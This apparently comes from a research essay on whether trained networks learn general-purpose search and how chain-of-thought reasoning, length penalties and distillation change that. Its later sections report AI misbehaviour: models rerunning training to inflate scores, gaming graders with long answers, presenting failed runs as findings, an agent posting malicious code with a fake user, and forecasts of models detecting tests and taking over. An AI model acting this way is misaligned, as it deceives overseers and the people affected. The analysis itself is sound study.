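When a network has capacity to spare, the order in which training builds strategies can matter more than how compact they end up. If gradient descent strongly favored one kind of model, it would eventually turn whatever it built first into that kind, but if its preference is weak, an early strategy may persist. This happened with the bandit networks near the boundary, where identical training produced some networks that explored and others that never did.

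Carlsmith also compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for a payment at the end and the other out of passion for it. The second would probably be better at it, because they would have developed tastes and habits that suit the work. Similarly, a network with many heuristics for its task might outperform one that has to reason from a distant goal to each action. Carlsmith doesn't give this argument much weight, but it resembles Vendrov's point that search competes with better heuristics.

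### How the premises hold up in experiments

The compression argument and Vendrov's objection depend on different premises, and none of them holds in every experiment:

| Premise | Who needs it | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training favors short programs | Compression argument | Weight decay moved networks from memorized sums to a general method | The same networks returned to memorizing when the dataset shrank; Jacot links small weights in networks without loops to circuit size, which can differ greatly from program length |
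| No heuristic is both shorter than search and about as good | Compression argument | Networks learned to search on graphs without shortcuts | DT-Net behaved like dead-end filling on mazes |
| Gradient descent can reach a search procedure | Compression argument and Wentworth's replies | Path-finding networks succeeded when training included easy problems | Networks failed on star graphs with long branches |
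| Search takes up too much of the budget | Vendrov | Two-layer networks in the experiments of Ye and colleagues were reliable only up to 9 steps | The Sokoban network planned whole levels |
| Good heuristics are available | Vendrov | Counting links worked for most pairs of nodes in random graphs | Some puzzles have no usable shortcut |

Vendrov's exception for domains with few regularities fits the graph experiments, but mazes are a poor example of it because dead-end filling solves mazes without loops. A domain that looks random can still contain a useful shortcut, so it is necessary to check for one before concluding that training will favor search.

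The budget is also less of an obstacle when a network can explore many paths at once. With the method that Ye and colleagues analyze, ten layers could reach 59,049 steps. Memory then becomes the tighter limit, because the method stores an entry for every pair of nodes. At one bit per entry, Vendrov's 100 kilobytes would be enough for a graph of about 900 nodes, which covers the 30-by-30 maze but only a minute fraction of the positions in chess. A network that plays chess therefore has to ignore nearly all positions and use heuristics to choose which ones to examine.

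Two findings fit Wentworth's picture of heuristics as parts of a search. The Sokoban network's search uses a heuristic of extending paths straight ahead unless something blocks them. Ma and Sojoudi observe that large trained models appear to search approximately, guided by heuristics. But there is less evidence for the retargetable search that Wentworth expects, because the networks that accept new goals work only on small graphs.

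Reachability is the premise most likely to fail when the others hold. Xu and colleagues found that more layers, wider layers or more attention heads didn't help a small transformer learn to search longer branches. Much larger language models could handle more branches, but only slightly longer ones. Some models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly, so a shortage of computation can't be the main reason for these limits. Even when a search is compact, fits the budget and outperforms every heuristic, gradient descent may therefore not find it unless training includes easier problems that reward part of it.

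## What changes when models reason in text?

Leading language models can write out pages of working, known as a *chain of thought*, over many forward passes before they answer. Vendrov's objection to inner search relied on the fixed amount of computation in a single pass, and a chain of thought removes that limit.

### How writing adds steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a forward pass. Later passes can use the internal activity of earlier ones, but only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. If one pass allows $L$ sequential steps, writing $T$ tokens before the answer therefore allows about $L(T+1)$. In Vendrov's example of 50 steps per pass, writing 1,000 tokens first raises the limit to about 50,000 steps.

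*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ operations can. But according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), written steps help much with sequential problems only if their number grows in proportion to the length of the input, not just its logarithm. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is the difference between 1,000 steps and about 10.

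In the 30-by-30 maze, a model could write out a depth-first search, recording each cell it enters and noting when it backs up from a dead end. It passes through each of the 899 openings at most twice, so it needs at most 1,798 moves. To choose a move, it only has to check which neighboring cells are open and which of them already appear in its notes.

Writing out steps also lets a model store search more compactly. A network without loops had to lay out 180,000 separate updates to run breadth-first search in one pass. A model that writes uses the same weights for every token, so it can store the rule for a single step and repeat it. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a similar example from arithmetic. To multiply 7 by 48 directly, a model may have to learn all 900 products of a one-digit and a two-digit number. With written steps, it can add 7 × 40 and 7 × 8, which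 takes only the 100 one-digit products plus rules for multiplying by ten and adding. The compression argument for search is therefore stronger for models that write than for models that answer at once.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that reasoning in text helps only on inherently serial tasks, where each step needs the result of the one before. The steps don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps can, in the same number of repetitions.

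### What reinforcement learning rewards

A model that could write out a search won't necessarily learn to do so. Saparov and colleagues' small networks still struggled with larger graphs even when they could write intermediate steps. Developers now encourage models to learn it through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and code. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Gradient descent then makes the text of better-than-average solutions more likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

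A simple calculation shows which problems reward search. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the model can recognize a correct solution when it has one. If it makes up to $k$ independent attempts in its working, it succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem 95% of the time in one attempt, four attempts make success almost certain, a gain of 5 percentage points. If it solves the problem 20% of the time, four attempts raise the chance to 59%, a gain of 39 points. At 1%, they raise it only to 3.9%. Proposing, checking and backtracking therefore help most on hard problems that the model can sometimes solve in one attempt. The results in *AdaptThink* (2025) are consistent with this. On the easiest of five levels of math problems, a reasoning model did slightly better when it skipped written reasoning, and on the next two it did about as well.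 Reasoning helped notably only on harder problems.

Training on varied problems should also strengthen the reward for checking and retrying, because that habit helps with algebra, programming and puzzles. A model trained on only one kind of problem could learn a fixed procedure and rarely need another attempt.

But rewarding a model for its final answer also reinforces working that only looks like reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested models on unfamiliar tasks, lengths and formats. One model had learned from problems that applied a rule to a string of letters twice. When a problem applied the rule only once, turning AABD into NNOQ, the model wrote NNOQ in its working, then added another step and answered AABD. It had copied the number of steps in its training examples instead of following the problem.

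### A price on every token

In a standard forward pass, an extra circuit takes no extra computation. Every token of written reasoning does, and developers often penalize length to save time and money. This is a much closer match for the energy that a brain uses than anything in a single pass. In its simplest form, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma\,l & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

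where $l$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the price of each. With invented numbers and a price of 0.0001, the average rewards might be:

| Problem | Method | Chance of being right | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Long search | 80% | 4,000 | 0.48 |
| Medium | Quick answer | 60% | 1,000 | 0.54 |
| Hard | Long search | 50% | 4,000 | 0.30 |
| Hard | Quick answer | 10% | 1,000 | 0.09 |

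On the medium problem, training favors the quick answer even though it is wrong twice as often. Training still favors search on the hard problem, but a model that has learned to be brief on most problems may also be too brief on this one.

Penalizing long reasoning can reduce accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on the length of the whole solution shortened reasoning by over 56% on average but lowered accuracy by 3.9% on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. A fixed penalty for each step severely hurt performance on AIME, a much harder competition. The paper's own method, SWAP, divides the penalty unevenly among the steps and averaged 53.4% accuracy with 3,486 tokens per solution. Dividing it evenly took 4,676 tokens to reach the same accuracy. So some of the reasoning was unnecessary, but a penalty that doesn't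 distinguish between steps removes useful ones too.

NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor reinforcement learning rather than to the length penalty itself. It uses the simplest penalty, cutting off any solution that runs past a limit. With better training settings, its models wrote over 70% less and were more accurate than all earlier models trained for brevity. Shorter solutions also made it practical to search by writing several in parallel. When a 7-billion-parameter model did this, its accuracy was 28% higher than that of the comparable DeepSeek-R1 model, with less delay.

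Another remedy is to reduce the length penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty for correct solutions by $s^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solve the problem and $\gamma$ here is a constant that sets how much difficulty matters. If $\gamma$ is 1 and one attempt in ten succeeds, a correct solution receives a tenth of the usual penalty. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) compared lengths only among correct solutions to the same question and centered the penalty on zero, so that a model could not raise its overall reward just by being brief. Even so, the penalty alone could make models shorten their reasoning and become less accurate.

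### Learning when not to think

Developers can train a model to skip reasoning on easy questions instead of shortening its reasoning on every question. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many such methods. Most use reinforcement learning to teach the model to choose between working through a question and answering at once.

*AdaptR1* (2026) applied this to questions that require combining several facts. On the Musique question set, the share of steps without written thinking rose from 13.02% to 50.67% during training, and the answers improved. The paper also describes cases where skipping the thinking made the answer worse. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), a model skipped its reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions but used it more often on AIME. Its direct answers were more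 accurate than its reasoned ones because it reserved reasoning for harder questions. In *Learning When to Think* (2025), reasoned answers were slightly less accurate for the same reason.

This is a milder change than the loss of in-context learning in small transformers, because the model can still reason, even if it doesn't always do so. It has learned a heuristic for judging how hard a question is. It would probably make mistakes on hard questions that look easy, and high scores on familiar math problems can't rule that out.

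### Distilling the reasoning away

Distillation trains one model to imitate the output of another. At the extreme, the student model learns only the answers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of grade-school word problems with written steps and 5.2% after training to answer directly. Leaving out the steps saved tokens but reduced the number of correct answers by about three quarters. Modern models store far more and would do better, but they still have to compute a direct answer in one pass.

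Training can also weaken reasoning when the teacher sees the correct answer while writing the solution. Developers often allow this because it yields more usable examples. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only this step and found that showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the damage came from solutions that stated the answer early and then justified it. When the teacher didn't see the answer, the student scored 95.1%, about the same as the 95.2% it had before training. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. Every solution in the harmful set ended in the right answer, so checking answers could not have caught the problem.

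Training can improve the usual measure of success while the more general method gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) graded the individual steps of a student model's medical reasoning after the student had learned to imitate a stronger teacher. The student answered more questions correctly, but its error rate rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points in most kinds of step, and by more in the kind most important for diagnosis. Similarly, Singh and colleagues' transformers lost in-context learning while their error on the training task kept falling.

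### How flexible are the leading models?

The clearest evidence that written reasoning can support a long search comes from mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this holds even for the best arrangements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

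OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or connected it to a program that searches through proof strategies. The model produced the argument in a single run. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, quote a turning point from its chain of thought. The model noted that the best arrangements might require enormously complicated algebraic numbers. It then suggested that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and turned to the number systems that the proof uses. The model could not have memorized this solution, because nobody had found it before.

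But the ingredients were mostly familiar. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier work in number theory and say the new part is the use of number systems of ever-increasing size. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, thinks AI's advantage is partly persistence, because it can follow unpromising lines for longer without getting overwhelmed. His description fits a good search through known methods.

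Search can also work when a program outside the model directs it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) later gave the same problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, inside a program that ran many agents. Over 15 rounds, the program recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts and used them to choose what to try next. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's proof.

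Models look much weaker on less clearly defined work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported that the leaders at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the group's criteria on average. In one case described there, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a habit of checking surprising results would have caught. It ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

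Inventing a method was harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to develop a new training technique. At comparable training times, the better of their two methods achieved 15% of the improvement from a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. That method also seems to have come from existing ones. The study described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) also found few new ideas among its AI research agents. However, the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code, and 20 of the 62 in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

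These findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems and announced a success, while Epoch averaged over everything its models did. Both found models recombining existing ideas, but in mathematics a new combination can settle a famous question. A proof, unlike a research plan, can also be tested for validity, so training can reward a long search for a valid one.

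Models' reliance on first attempts may come from how they learn. Once an answer is correct, a pass-or-fail reward gives no extra credit for a better one, and a length penalty discourages looking for it. The model's Erdős proof shows signs of this. It required many prime numbers to behave in a particular way, but Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough.

Models' flexibility has real limits, but these are changing quickly, and a weak result in one test may reflect the test's set-up or soon be out of date. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the same model did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when different software connected it to the tasks. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at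 the lowest difficulty within six months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of real freelance projects that AI completed as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

### Is a written search a mesa-optimizer?

A model that writes out a goal, lists several approaches and chooses the most promising is doing general-purpose search in the sense used here. It can also take on a new goal when the user gives it one. This is much closer to the retargetable search that Wentworth expects than what the graph networks did, because the only new goal they could accept was another node.

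Whether a written search counts as mesa-optimization depends on whether the text is part of the system and whether it determines the model's answer. The 2019 definition requires the search to be internal. If the system is only the network's weights and the activity within one pass, most of a written search lies outside it. It seems more sensible to include the text, because the model wrote it and its later steps depend on it. When a problem needs more steps in a row than one pass allows, the text has to carry some of the computation. On easier problems, the model may already have its answer before it writes out the working, so the working may not determine the answer.

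The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. A written search often has one, such as "find an arrangement with more unit distances", but that objective usually comes from the user and lasts only as long as the task. The safety concern is about an objective that the model learned in training and brings to every task. If a model competently pursues the user's goal in its chain of thought, that is not evidence for or against such an objective.

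The evaluation step is a better place to look, because the model has to decide what counts as good. In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Their written reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". At that point, the score had replaced the stated goal of finding a useful technique. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. To be evidence of a lasting objective, the same preference would have to appear across many unrelated tasks, including unscored ones.

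### Gaming the grading without much search

A model can exploit its grader with a very simple rule. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty wrote longer and longer answers while the length of its reasoning barely changed. The grader apparently favored long answers, and the model learned to supply them. That takes no plan and no inner objective, only a heuristic that earns reward. (Here a length penalty helped, because with it the reasoning grew along with the answers.)

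Some forecasts of disaster start from this problem. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He added that models can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

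None of this depends on whether gradient descent favors general search within a forward pass. A model could learn to please graders through thousands of separate heuristics and still behave badly when a grader can't tell good work from bad, so Vendrov's objection and the evidence of heuristics in trained networks do little to weaken this part of the forecast.

The forecast still depends partly on flexible reasoning. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and people can no longer stop them. That would take a great deal of planning, but the planning can happen in text. His main example was a Claude agent that, during a safety evaluation, posted malicious code and then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. The agent was working around an obstacle to its assigned task, and its behavior can be explained without a hidden objective.

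Progress in grading could more easily make the forecast wrong. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that better graders and fixes for reward gaming would help for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.
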